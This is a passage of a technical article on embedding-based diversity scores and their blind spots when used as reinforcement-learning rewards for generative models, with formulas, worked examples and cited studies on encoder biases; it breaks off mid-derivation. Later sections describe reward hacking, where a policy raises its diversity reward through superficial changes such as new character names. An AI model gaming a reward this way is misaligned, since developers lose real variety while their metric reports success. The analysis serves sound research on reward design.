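# Blind spots of embedding-based diversity measures when used as training targets

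## How is diversity scored with embeddings, and how does the score become a training target?

An embedding diversity score is a number that summarizes how varied a set of texts, images or other items is. To compute one, a researcher passes each item through an encoder, a pretrained neural network that turns it into a vector called an embedding, typically of several hundred numbers. The researcher then measures how widely the embeddings spread. Researchers have long used such scores to describe datasets and compare generative models. Developers now also use a score as a diversity target, which means they turn it into a reward or a loss and train a model to raise the score.

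If a diversity score misses something, the results are misleading even when the score is used only for measurement. Using it as a training target can also alter the model, because training leaves the model free to change in any way the score does not detect.

For each prompt, a generative model defines a probability distribution over possible outputs, which the reinforcement learning literature calls the policy. Asking a model for a joke about coffee a hundred times samples that distribution, and might produce sixty different jokes or the same joke every time. The distinct kinds of output in the distribution are its modes. A loss of variety along some axis, such as topic, style, problem-solving strategy or viewpoint, is called collapse or homogenization.

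### Why post-training narrows a model

Developers first pretrain a language model on a large amount of text to produce a base model, then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which includes supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference optimization on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on a reward. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked diversity through these stages in Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers release a checkpoint from every stage. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 and 0.11 in the two finished assistants, and the effective number of distinct answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. The assistant trained on the reasoning traces of two teacher models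 lost 62% of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning, while the assistant trained on broader data lost 38% in that stage and a further 23% of the original amount in preference optimization. Models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93%. Some of the decline is harmless, since a model that stops making varied mistakes becomes less diverse. When the researchers counted only correct outputs, 83% of the drop remained on an instruction-following test, compared with 38% on a programming test.

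Part of the explanation lies in the training objective. Reinforcement learning for language models usually maximizes expected reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting away from a reference model. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The policy that maximizes this objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

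Here $R(y)$ is the reward for output $y$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw two consequences from the formula. First, small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. With $\beta = 0.001$, their example of a weak penalty, if two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.01 higher, it ends up $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. Second, if two answers earn the same reward, their relative probability stays the same as in the reference model. This is the common case in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer, so a correct but unusual solution stays unusual. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that badly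 specified rewards and excessive KL pressure contribute to collapse, but that maximizing expected return over final outputs causes it even without them.

Human preference data also push models toward less varied output. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that, in 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had judged equally correct, the raters still gave higher helpfulness ratings to the text to which a base model assigned a higher probability. If the reward includes this familiarity bonus with weight $\alpha$, the optimal policy raises the reference probabilities to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha$ equal to $\beta$, for example, a joke that was three times as likely as another of the same quality becomes nine times as likely.

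Collapse is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) defines collapse as outputs that are more similar to one another than those of a target distribution, and reports that some models on some datasets instead vary more than the target. This complicates any training method that treats more spread as always better.

### What the encoder was trained to do

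An encoder's training task determines which inputs it places close together. Sentence encoders learn largely from pairs of texts with related meanings, such as paraphrases or questions and their answers. Training pulls the vectors of each pair together and pushes the vectors of unrelated texts apart. Inception-v3, for years the usual choice for images, learned to sort photographs into the thousand categories of the ImageNet dataset, and its embedding comes from a late layer of that classifier. CLIP learned to match images with their captions.

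These tasks determine which inputs are embedded far apart. A paraphrase encoder is likely to place two wordings of one claim close together, because its training treated the wording as noise. A photograph classifier needs to separate a beagle from a teapot, but separating two beagles in different poses doesn't help it classify them. CLIP is most likely to encode whatever people tend to mention in captions. A property that the task never depended on may still affect the distances by accident, but nothing guarantees that it affects them much.

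A small experiment with speech shows how the score depends on the encoder. In *emb-diversity*, a paper on a software tool for computing these scores, Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) built four audio datasets with the same 327 sentences, divided among two, three, four or five speakers. With an encoder trained to recognize speakers, the effective number of distinct items rose from 12.6 for two speakers to 26.5 for five. A text encoder run on the transcripts would have given all four datasets the same score, because the transcripts are identical. The calculation after the encoder is the same in both cases, so a user can't tell from the formula alone which kind of variety the score measures.

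### The formulas

Almost all of the scores start from cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal (perpendicular) vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Cosine distance is one minus this value. Mean pairwise distance averages it over all pairs in a set of $n$ embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_n$:

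$$D_{\text{pair}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\bigr)$$

The Vendi Score treats the set as a whole. Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, took the idea from ecology, where the exponential of the entropy of the species distribution gives an "effective number" of species. A forest with ten equally common species has an effective number of ten; if one of them makes up nearly all the trees, the number is close to one. To do without species labels, Friedman and Dieng fill an $n \times n$ matrix $K$ with the similarities between items, with ones on the diagonal, and divide it by $n$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ of the resulting matrix are never negative and sum to one, so they can stand in for the species' shares:

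$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Bigr)$$

With cosine similarity, each eigenvalue is the share of the embeddings' total squared length along one of a set of orthogonal directions. The score ranges from 1, when all items are identical, to $n$, when their embeddings are all orthogonal to one another.

The log-determinant score measures volume. The determinant of the similarity matrix $L$ equals the squared volume of the solid that the embeddings span, and the volume shrinks as the vectors line up. Any exact duplicate flattens the solid completely, which makes the determinant zero and its logarithm minus infinity. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, who use the score as a reward in an algorithm called DQO, found that such extreme values destabilized training. They therefore add the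 identity matrix $I$:

$$D_{\det} = \log\det(L+I) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log(1+\mu_i)$$

where $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n$ are the eigenvalues of $L$.

Three responses suffice to work all of this out by hand. Suppose two are identical and the third is orthogonal to both. The three pairwise distances are 0, 1 and 1, with mean 0.67. The similarity matrix is

$$L = K = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

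with eigenvalues 2, 1 and 0. Division by three gives shares of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, whose entropy is 0.637, and the exponential of that is a Vendi Score of 1.89. The result falls short of 2 because the two kinds of response are not equally common. For the log-determinant, adding the identity turns the eigenvalues into 3, 2 and 1, their product is 6, and $\log 6$ is 1.79. The table sets this case between the two extremes.

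| Three responses | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi Score | log det(L+I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 | 1.39 |
| Two identical, one orthogonal | 0.67 | 1.89 | 1.79 |
| All orthogonal | 1 | 3 | 2.08 |

The scores rank the rows in the same order but divide the total gain from the top row to the bottom differently. Mean pairwise distance assigns 67% of the gain to the second distinct response and 33% to the third, the Vendi Score assigns 44% and 56%, and the log-determinant assigns 58% and 42%. These differences hardly matter in a table of results, but they matter in training because the size of each step determines how much a model can gain from a third kind of answer once it has two.

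The constant in the log-determinant has a similar effect. Some measurement studies add a millionth of the identity matrix instead of the full matrix. The middle row then drops to about −13.1 while the bottom row is 0, so a single duplicate affects the score more than almost anything else.

### Scores that need reference data

The three scores above need only the outputs themselves. The Fréchet distance compares the outputs with a reference set, usually real images. One computes the mean and covariance of the embeddings in each set, treats both sets as Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds, and measures the distance between the clouds:

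$$d^2 = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscripts $r$ and $g$ stand for real and generated, $\mu$ now denotes a mean, $\Sigma$ a covariance matrix, and $\operatorname{Tr}$ the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With Inception-v3 as the encoder, this is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the usual metric for image generators. Lower scores are better. In one dimension the formula reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, so comparison with the reference set penalizes a generator whose outputs spread either less or more than the real data.

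A reference-free score has no such optimum in the middle. It rises with spread, whatever its source, so Friedman and Dieng recommend using the Vendi Score alongside a measure of quality. Developers who train models on open-ended requests seldom have a representative collection of good answers to each one, so work on text relies mostly on reference-free scores, which don't require one.

There are many more of these than the three defined here. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, catalogued 21 measures and sorted them into four families by the main step of the calculation:

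- Distance-based measures aggregate pairwise distances directly. Mean pairwise distance belongs here, as does the average distance from each item to its nearest neighbour (Chamfer distance).
- Geometry-based measures describe the shape of the cloud of points, for instance its volume. The log-determinant is one of them.
- Distribution-based measures, such as the Vendi Score, compute an entropy or a similar property of how the items are distributed.
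- Graph-based measures treat the items as nodes in a network. Graph Entropy, for example, asks how evenly each item's distances to all the others are distributed.

The same paper tested whether the measures respond to three components of diversity: how many categories a dataset contains, how evenly the items fall into them, and how different the categories are. Six measures ranked the datasets almost correctly on all three components when the data were artificial vectors and the researchers controlled every factor, but none did so on sentences from Wikipedia. There, mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, lost about half of its correlation with the true order, and the log-determinant's correlation for differences between categories fell from 1.00 to 0.24. Graph Entropy did best overall, at 0.88. Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance at all, although its results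 depended considerably on the encoder.

It is unclear how far that ranking applies to training, because each test dataset held 10,000 sentences, while a training algorithm scores groups of about ten responses.

### Turning the score into a reward

Reinforcement learning requires only a numerical score for each response, so almost any diversity measure can be used as a training target.

1. The current policy generates a group of responses to one prompt.
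2. A reward model or an automatic checker grades each response for quality.
3. The encoder embeds the responses, and the program computes their similarities and a diversity score for the group.
4. The program divides that score into a credit for each response and combines the credit with the quality grade.
5. The update makes responses with a high total more probable and those with a low total less probable.

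The fourth step needs some care, because diversity is a property of the group and the update works on single responses. If every member received the group's score, a response that merely repeated its neighbour would earn as much as the one that brought in something new. The common solution is to credit each response with its marginal contribution, the difference between the score of the full group $S$ and the score of the group without it:

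$$\Delta_i = D(S) - D(S\setminus\{i\})$$

In the worked example, the three responses have a mean pairwise distance of 0.67. Removing the unusual response leaves two duplicates at distance 0, so the unusual response contributes 0.67. Removing one of the duplicates leaves two orthogonal responses at distance 1, so each duplicate contributes 0.67 − 1, or −0.33. With the log-determinant, the unusual response contributes 0.69 and each duplicate contributes 0.41. Chen and colleagues prove that in their version, a response's credit is never negative and never exceeds $\log(1+k)$ for a group of $k$ responses, which keeps the diversity term from overwhelming the quality reward.

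Published methods differ in the details. *SetPO* (2026), which trains models for reasoning tasks, also credits each response with its leave-one-out contribution. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to rewrite example solutions. It uses mean pairwise distance, halves each distance so that it lies between 0 and 1, and sets negative contributions to zero. It computes diversity only among rewrites that pass a correctness check, and those that fail get no reward. Chen and colleagues add the diversity credit to the quality reward. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes a baseline method that instead multiplies quality by a response's mean distance from the rest of its group, so a response with zero quality gains nothing from being unusual. It also describes DARLING, which at this step uses a trained classifier instead of embedding distances. The classifier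 sorts the responses into groups with equivalent meaning, and a response earns more the fewer equivalents it has.

For mean pairwise distance, some of this variety is only apparent. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) gives a short derivation. Let $c_i$ be the average distance from response $i$ to the others in a group of $G$. Then

$$\Delta_i=\frac{2}{G-2}\,\bigl(c_i-D_{\text{pair}}\bigr)$$

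In the example, $c_i$ is 1 for the unusual response and 0.5 for each duplicate, and the formula gives 0.67 and −0.33, as before. Marginal contribution is a shifted and rescaled version of average distance, so the two become identical once a training algorithm standardizes the credits within the group. Wang and colleagues cut off the negative values, which breaks the equivalence because it removes the difference between a mildly redundant response and a very redundant one.

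The training algorithm can also weaken the credit a response gets for diversity. Many of these methods build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each response's reward with the average of its group. According to *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), a bonus based on pairwise distances then reaches the update with only $(K-2)/(2(K-1))$ of its true weight, where $K$ is the group size. This fraction is always less than half. It is a third for four responses and 44% for ten. The bonus shrinks because a response that moves away from its neighbours also increases their distances, which raises the average subtracted from its own reward. With two responses, both have the same distance bonus, so subtracting the average leaves zero, and two different good answers get no more credit than the same good answer given twice. The paper's remedy is to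 credit each response with its marginal contribution to the whole group's reward. A weak result from a diversity reward may therefore be due to subtracting the group average as much as to a fault in the encoder.

Groups are small because the policy has to generate every response in full. Chen and colleagues use four responses per prompt and tested two to eight; Wang and colleagues use ten. A group of four contains six pairs, so the score for each prompt is a rough estimate, and training depends on the errors averaging out over many prompts.

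### Turning the score into a loss

Reward-based training treats the encoder and the formula as a black box. If the outputs vary continuously, a developer can skip the credits and differentiate the score itself. Pixels allow this: a slightly brighter pixel changes the embedding slightly, and the embedding changes the score. The chain rule then carries the gradient back to the model's parameters $\theta$:

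$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial\theta}=\sum_i\frac{\partial D}{\partial e_i}\,\frac{\partial e_i}{\partial y_i}\,\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial\theta}$$

The middle factor is the derivative of the encoder with respect to its input $y_i$. It shows how to change each pixel of an image to move its embedding in the desired direction, which is far more information than a single reward per image. Some image generators train on the Fréchet distance in this way. Text consists of discrete tokens, which can't be changed slightly as pixels can, so the gradient can't pass through them. Work on language models therefore mostly uses rewards instead. An intermediate option, which Chen and colleagues attribute to Chung and co-workers, keeps an ordinary preference-optimization loss but gives more weight to training examples whose embeddings are far from those of the alternatives.

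With either method, developers normally keep the encoder's weights fixed during training. This is partly because a fixed encoder adds little computing time, while training it would require data, memory and an objective of its own. The encoder in Chen and colleagues' main experiments, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is small and reads a finished response in one pass, whereas the policy has to produce it token by token. A training step on reasoning problems took 36.2 seconds with the diversity term and 36.8 without it. On creative writing, which had the largest relative slowdown, the term increased the time from 21.0 to 22.5 seconds.

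The other reason to freeze the encoder is stability. If the encoder changed during the run, the same four responses could earn one score at step 100 and another at step 1,000, so the policy would be optimizing a changing reward. With a differentiable loss the problem would be worse, since the optimizer could raise the score by training the encoder to spread its vectors apart without changing the outputs. Freezing the weights prevents both problems. It also means that any responses the encoder places close together at the start of training stay close together until the end, however much the policy changes.

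## What can a score from a fixed encoder not see in principle?

To score the diversity of a set of outputs, an encoder first reduces each output to an embedding of a few hundred numbers, and a formula then reduces all the embeddings to a single number. Both steps discard information, so two sets of outputs can differ greatly and still get the same score. A blind direction is a change in the outputs that leaves the embeddings or the score almost unchanged.

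### What the encoder discards

Let $f$ be the encoder, and let $\pi$ and $\pi'$ be two policies that answer the same prompt. Suppose their outputs differ, but the embeddings $f(y)$ of those outputs have the same distribution. Then $n$ independent samples from $\pi$ produce sets of embeddings with the same distribution as $n$ samples from $\pi'$. A diversity score $D$ is a function of the embeddings alone, so

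$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[D]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[D]$$

No formula, including the Fréchet distance, can detect a difference that the encoder has already removed, however many samples it uses. Some text encoders, for example, convert everything to lower case before processing it. With such an encoder, a policy that always writes plain prose gets the same score as one that writes the same prose but sometimes puts words in capitals for comic effect.

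Exact ties like this are rare, since most changes to a text move its embedding at least a little. Near-ties matter more in practice. If the embeddings have length 1 and a change moves none of them by more than $\delta$, each cosine changes by at most $2\delta$, and so does the mean pairwise distance. For example, if no embedding moves by more than 0.01, the score changes by at most 0.02.

Some formulas are much more sensitive to small changes in the embeddings. One example is the log-determinant of the cosine similarity matrix for two responses, with a millionth of the identity matrix added for stability. It is −13.1 if the responses are identical and −3.9 if their cosine similarity is 0.99. With the full identity matrix added instead, the two values are 1.099 and 1.105. A tiny stabilizing constant therefore makes the score sensitive to slight differences, but it also gives a policy a large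 reward for producing them, for example by changing a word in an otherwise copied answer.

The score also can't measure repetition across prompts, however good the encoder is, because training programs compute it separately for each prompt. A model that answers every request for a story with the same four plots can get full credit for diversity on each request.

### What the formula discards

Different sets of embeddings can also share a score. Mean pairwise distance is the easiest case to analyse, because for $n$ embeddings of length 1 it depends on nothing except the length of their average $\bar e$:

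$$D_{\text{pair}}=\frac{n}{n-1}\bigl(1-\lVert\bar e\rVert^2\bigr)$$

Any set of responses whose embeddings sum to zero gets the maximum score. Suppose two of four responses share one embedding and the other two share its opposite. Two of the six pairwise cosine distances are 0 and four are 2, so the mean is 1.33. Four mutually orthogonal responses have a mean of only 1.00, although they contain twice as many distinct answers.

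| Four responses | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi Score | det(L+I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Two opposite pairs | 1.33 | 1 | 5 |
| All orthogonal | 1.00 | 4 | 16 |

The determinant is an improvement because it ranks the orthogonal responses far above the opposite pairs. But the determinant and the Vendi Score each give the opposite pairs the same value as four copies of a single answer. With cosine similarity, both measures depend on the line each embedding lies along and ignore its direction along that line.

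This example is extreme, because answers to one prompt seldom point in opposite directions, but the problem also occurs at ordinary distances. Ten responses that are each 0.3 from every other have a mean pairwise distance of 0.3. So do ten responses made up of two answers, each given five times, if the two answers are 0.54 apart. The Vendi Score does separate these sets, with 3.24 for the first and 1.79 for the second.

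However, the Vendi Score can also give different sets of embeddings the same score. Friedman and Dieng note that, when similarity is an inner product of embeddings, the eigenvalues in the Vendi Score are those of the embeddings' covariance matrix (computed without subtracting the mean). Two sets with the same matrix therefore get the same score. For example, a hundred embeddings spaced evenly around a circle have a Vendi Score of 2, the same as fifty copies each of two orthogonal answers. A similarity function that falls off more sharply with distance would give these sets different scores.

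The Fréchet distance uses only means and covariances too. In one dimension, a generator that puts half its outputs at −1 and half at +1 has the same mean and standard deviation as a standard bell curve, so its distance from that curve is zero. *PLDiv* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) compares such cases to Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that share their summary statistics but look very different when plotted.

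### Can axioms identify a better formula?

One response to these ties is to write down what a diversity measure ought to do and look for a formula that does it. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, proposed three axioms for sets of a fixed size:

- Monotonicity: if some pairwise distances grow and none shrinks, the score rises.
- Uniqueness: if a new item replaces a duplicate, the score rises.
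- Continuity: small changes in the distances never make the score jump.

None of the 14 existing measures they examined satisfies all three. Mean pairwise distance fails uniqueness, while the Vendi Score and the determinant fail both uniqueness and monotonicity. In one of their examples, three responses have similarities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. Raising the lowest similarity to 0.3 makes the responses more alike, yet the determinant grows from 0.278 to 0.312. This happens because when two responses are nearly orthogonal to each other but both close to a third, the third lies almost in their plane, so the three vectors span less volume.

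Adding the identity matrix, as Chen and colleagues do in training, removes the fault at these values but not at others. If the lowest similarity rises from 0.1 to 0.2 instead, $\det(L+I)$ still grows, but only from 6.36 to 6.39, which would hardly influence a training run.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova's distinction between comparison and optimization is more important for training. A measure fails at comparison if it ranks a less diverse set above a more diverse one, and at optimization if the set with the highest score is not diverse. They place 16 points in a unit square. The highest possible mean pairwise distance is 0.91, which comes from putting four points on each corner, while points spread over the whole square score 0.71. A policy that maximized this score would move towards repeating four answers and stop producing the answers in between.

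A diversity measure that is bad at comparing datasets can still be a good training target. The "energy" measure, which treats items as electric charges that repel one another, drops to minus infinity if a set contains even one duplicate, so it can't rank two sets that both contain duplicates. It works well as a target because close pairs lower it the most, so maximizing it pushes the closest items apart and spreads the set out. Mironov and Prokhorenkova advise against using it to compare arbitrary datasets but consider it safe to optimize. A developer who relies on benchmarks that only test rankings can therefore choose the wrong training target.

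Mironov and Prokhorenkova did construct two measures that satisfy all three axioms, but both are NP-hard, which means that no known method computes them efficiently for large sets. This is less of an obstacle in training than in the evaluation of datasets. A group of ten responses has only 1,024 subsets, and a program can check them all. For larger sets, Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Kernel Diversity*, offer a measure that a randomized algorithm can approximate quickly. Each embedding becomes the centre of a hill with a volume of 1, and the score is the volume that all the hills cover together, with overlaps counted once. Two responses at distance $r$ score

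$$1+\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+4\sigma^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ sets how far apart two responses must be to count as different. The score is 1 for duplicates, 1.71 at a distance of $2\sigma$, and close to 2 far beyond that. Ban and colleagues prove that the measure satisfies the three axioms whenever the distances are those between points in ordinary Euclidean space. They also show that restricting the inputs to such distances does not rescue the Vendi Score or the determinant.

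These axioms may not describe what a developer wants. Mironov and Prokhorenkova prove that a measure satisfying both uniqueness and continuity cannot depend on which items are duplicated. Limbeck, Andreeva and colleagues (2024), in *Metric Space Magnitude for Evaluating the Diversity of Latent Representations*, likewise require that adding a duplicate leave the score unchanged. Under either rule, a hundred samples containing four unrelated answers score the same whether each answer appears 25 times or one appears 97 times and the others once each. The Vendi Score is 4.00 in the first case and 1.18 in the second, and the lower score seems to describe a collapsed model better. The objection matters less in training, because a policy that gives one answer 97% of the time rarely produces the other three in a group of four samples. A balanced policy averages 2.7 distinct answers per group, and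 the lopsided one averages 1.1.

Axiom lists also differ in strictness, and the version of monotonicity that PLDiv satisfies covers only scaling all distances by the same factor. In its basic form, PLDiv is a quarter of the sum of the squared edge lengths in the shortest tree that connects the points. Four points on a line from 0 to 1 score 0.25 if two are at each end, but 0.08 if they are evenly spaced. As a training target, PLDiv would thus favour the same clustering as mean pairwise distance.

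Empirical tests show a different weakness, which is that embedding-based measures don't separate the components of diversity. Su and colleagues ranked 21 measures using EmbDivBench, a benchmark in which each test consists of five datasets that differ in a single component. The variety test raises the number of categories from 10 to 50, the balance test moves 50 categories from a heavily skewed distribution to an even one, and the disparity test spreads 50 categories across 10 to 50 broader domains. Several alternatives outperformed mean pairwise distance on all three components, but no measure responded to only one. During training, a rising score alone therefore can't be used to tell whether the policy has found new kinds of answer, balanced the existing kinds more evenly or made them more different from each other.

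The choice of encoder also changed how the measures performed. With the small encoder MiniLM, mean pairwise distance tracked neither variety nor balance well. With Qwen3 it tracked both fairly well, and with E5 it tracked balance closely but variety poorly. With an encoder trained to recognize writing style, the measures failed to track differences in topic, as expected. No axiom could have prevented this, because the axioms take the distances as given.

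### What dominates a text embedding

Research on sentence encoders gives some idea of which differences those distances reflect. In *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) generated simple sentences such as "The cat quickly vanishes" from a template. They compared 32,640 pairs and estimated how much each shared element raised a pair's cosine similarity. With the popular encoder all-mpnet-base-v2, a shared subject raised it by 2.26 standard deviations and a shared verb by 0.74. A shared adverb raised it by 0.33, not much more than the 0.24 for a shared final punctuation mark.

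The encoder's similarity scores also barely depended on who did what to whom. When two sentences shared both their subject and object nouns, similarity rose by 2.98 standard deviations if the nouns had the same roles and by 2.85 if the roles were swapped. If this carries over to longer texts, four stories with the same plot but different casts might score as more varied than four stories with different plots about the same baker. This extrapolates from artificial sentences of a few words, but it suggests that a policy could easily raise its diversity reward by changing the characters and keeping the plot.

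Negation can change a sentence's embedding even less than emphasis does. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with SONAR, another sentence encoder, and a long sentence about grants for former Fulbright scholars. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" produced a similarity of 0.96, while a negation produced 0.98. One example doesn't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a reversed claim can be closer to the original than a near-paraphrase is.

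The embedding of a longer text can also depend more on its beginning than on later passages. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, inserted irrelevant text into documents or deleted passages, and found that changes at the start lowered the similarity to the original by up to 12.3% more than changes at the end. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) compared whole texts with their parts. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large on one dataset, similarity to the whole text was 0.87 for the beginning, 0.75 for the middle and 0.73 for the end.

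Those last figures can't be explained only by writers putting their main point first. In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document and shuffled their order. With both encoders they tested, whichever article came first was best represented in the embedding. In documents that mixed languages, English articles were well represented wherever they appeared. The direction of the bias varies between encoders. *PosIR* (2026) found that Qwen3-Embedding-8B favours the beginning of a document and NV-Embed-v2 favours the end. A developer who rewards diversity in essays or long solutions would need to test the particular encoder, since a policy could get much of the reward by varying only the favoured part.

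These biases are possible partly because embeddings use far fewer independent directions than their length suggests. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, discarded more than 99.5% of the dimensions and lost very little accuracy in classification and clustering. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) had GPT-2 write 3,000 variations of a medical text and found that about 20 of 768 dimensions captured the differences between their embeddings, even at high sampling temperatures. For variations by the larger Mistral-7B, the number was between 10 and 21. With cosine similarity, the Vendi Score can't exceed the number of dimensions the embeddings occupy. This limit hardly matters for groups of ten, but for large samples of this kind the score would level off at a low value however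 many variations the model wrote.

An older paper, *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021), found a more drastic effect in the later layers of models such as BERT, where one to five dimensions determined nearly all the variation in cosine similarity. This result is less relevant because it concerns the internal vectors of language models, which, unlike sentence encoders, were not trained to make distances meaningful.

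An encoder can recognize a feature and still give it much less weight than other features in the distances between its vectors. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) showed this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained a small network to compute two features of a string of binary digits: an easy one, the value of a single digit, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in its internal vectors. A plot of the two main directions of variation showed two clusters, separated by the easy feature alone. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in language and vision tasks, though some combinations of architecture and task weakened or reversed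 them.

A probe, a small classifier trained on the embeddings, might detect an author's style almost perfectly even if style has a negligible effect on cosine distance. Evidence that the embeddings encode a feature therefore doesn't show that a diversity score will respond to it.

### A worked example: topic and style

The consequences of unequal weights are easiest to see in a model with two features. Suppose each output has one topic and one style, and the encoder gives topic a weight of 0.95 and style a weight of 0.05. One can build such an embedding by writing the topic as a vector $t$ with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, writing the style as a similar vector $s$, and joining the two:

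$$e=\bigl(\sqrt{0.95}\;t,\ \sqrt{0.05}\;s\bigr)$$

The cosine similarity of two outputs is then

$$k=0.95\cdot[\text{same topic}]+0.05\cdot[\text{same style}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Two outputs on one topic in different styles have a similarity of 0.95. Two outputs in one style on different topics have a similarity of 0.05.

Now let a policy produce every combination of $T$ topics and $S$ styles equally often. The normalized similarity matrix has three kinds of nonzero eigenvalue:

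- one eigenvalue of $0.95/T+0.05/S$, which corresponds to what all outputs share
- $T-1$ eigenvalues of $0.95/T$, which correspond to differences between topics
- $S-1$ eigenvalues of $0.05/S$, which correspond to differences between styles

With four topics and four styles, one eigenvalue is 0.25, three are 0.2375 and three are 0.0125. Their entropy is 1.535, which gives a Vendi Score of 4.64. If the policy keeps only one style, one eigenvalue is 0.2875 and three are 0.2375, and the score falls to 3.99. If it then adds a fifth topic, one eigenvalue is 0.24 and four are 0.19, and the score rises to 4.98, above the original 4.64.

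| Topics | Styles | Combinations | Vendi Score | Mean pairwise distance (large sample) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 4.64 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.99 | 0.713 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 4.98 | 0.760 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 5.75 | 0.798 |

Between the first row and the third, the score rises by 7% and mean pairwise distance also rises, but the number of combinations falls from 16 to 5. A developer who watched only the score would conclude that the policy had become more varied.

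The result depends on the weight given to style. The Vendi Score is more sensitive to style than style's 5% weight suggests, because entropy gives small eigenvalues a disproportionate influence. Losing three of the four styles lowers it by 14%, compared with 5% for mean pairwise distance. When style's weight exceeds about 8%, adding one topic no longer makes up for the lost styles in the Vendi Score. Adding two topics still does at 10%, where six topics in one style score 5.87 and the original 16 combinations score 5.10. How much lost variety a policy can offset this way depends on how many new topics it can reach.

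### Why training makes the problem worse

The last row of the table shows that the score doesn't reward losing styles as such. A policy with five topics and four styles would score highest. But the score provides little incentive to keep the styles, and other parts of training may discourage them.

Goodhart's law states that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Reinforcement learning researchers use the term "reward hacking" for a common form of this, in which the policy raises its reward in a way the developer didn't intend. When a diversity score is used as a training target, its correlation with the kinds of variety people care about may break down.

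Researchers often validate a diversity score by checking that it correlates with sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more or less random. Ba and colleagues tested how well PLDiv and three other scores predicted the temperature used to generate sets of ten responses, and how well they predicted human ratings of each set's diversity. Raising the temperature tends to make topic, style and wording vary more together, so a score that depended on topic alone would also rise and could pass the test. Training can change topic without changing style, so a correlation found across temperatures may not hold during training. Human ratings are a better standard, but the responses rated here also didn't come from a model trained to raise the score.

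The policy will tend to make whichever change raises the score most relative to the quality lost. If it currently covers four topics in one style, adding a second style would raise the Vendi Score by 0.35, and adding a fifth topic would raise it by 0.99. The policy therefore does better to add the topic, unless that reduces quality or increases deviation from the reference model nearly three times as much as adding the style would. The same applies to the biases of real encoders. If new character names move the embedding further than a new plot does, and are easier to produce, the reward favours new names.

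For outputs that the encoder can't distinguish at all, the effect of training has an exact form. Suppose the total reward is a quality reward $Q(y)$ plus a diversity credit that depends only on the embedding. In the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the credit is the same for two outputs $y$ and $y'$ with the same embedding, so it cancels from their ratio:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(y)-Q(y')}{\beta}\right)$$

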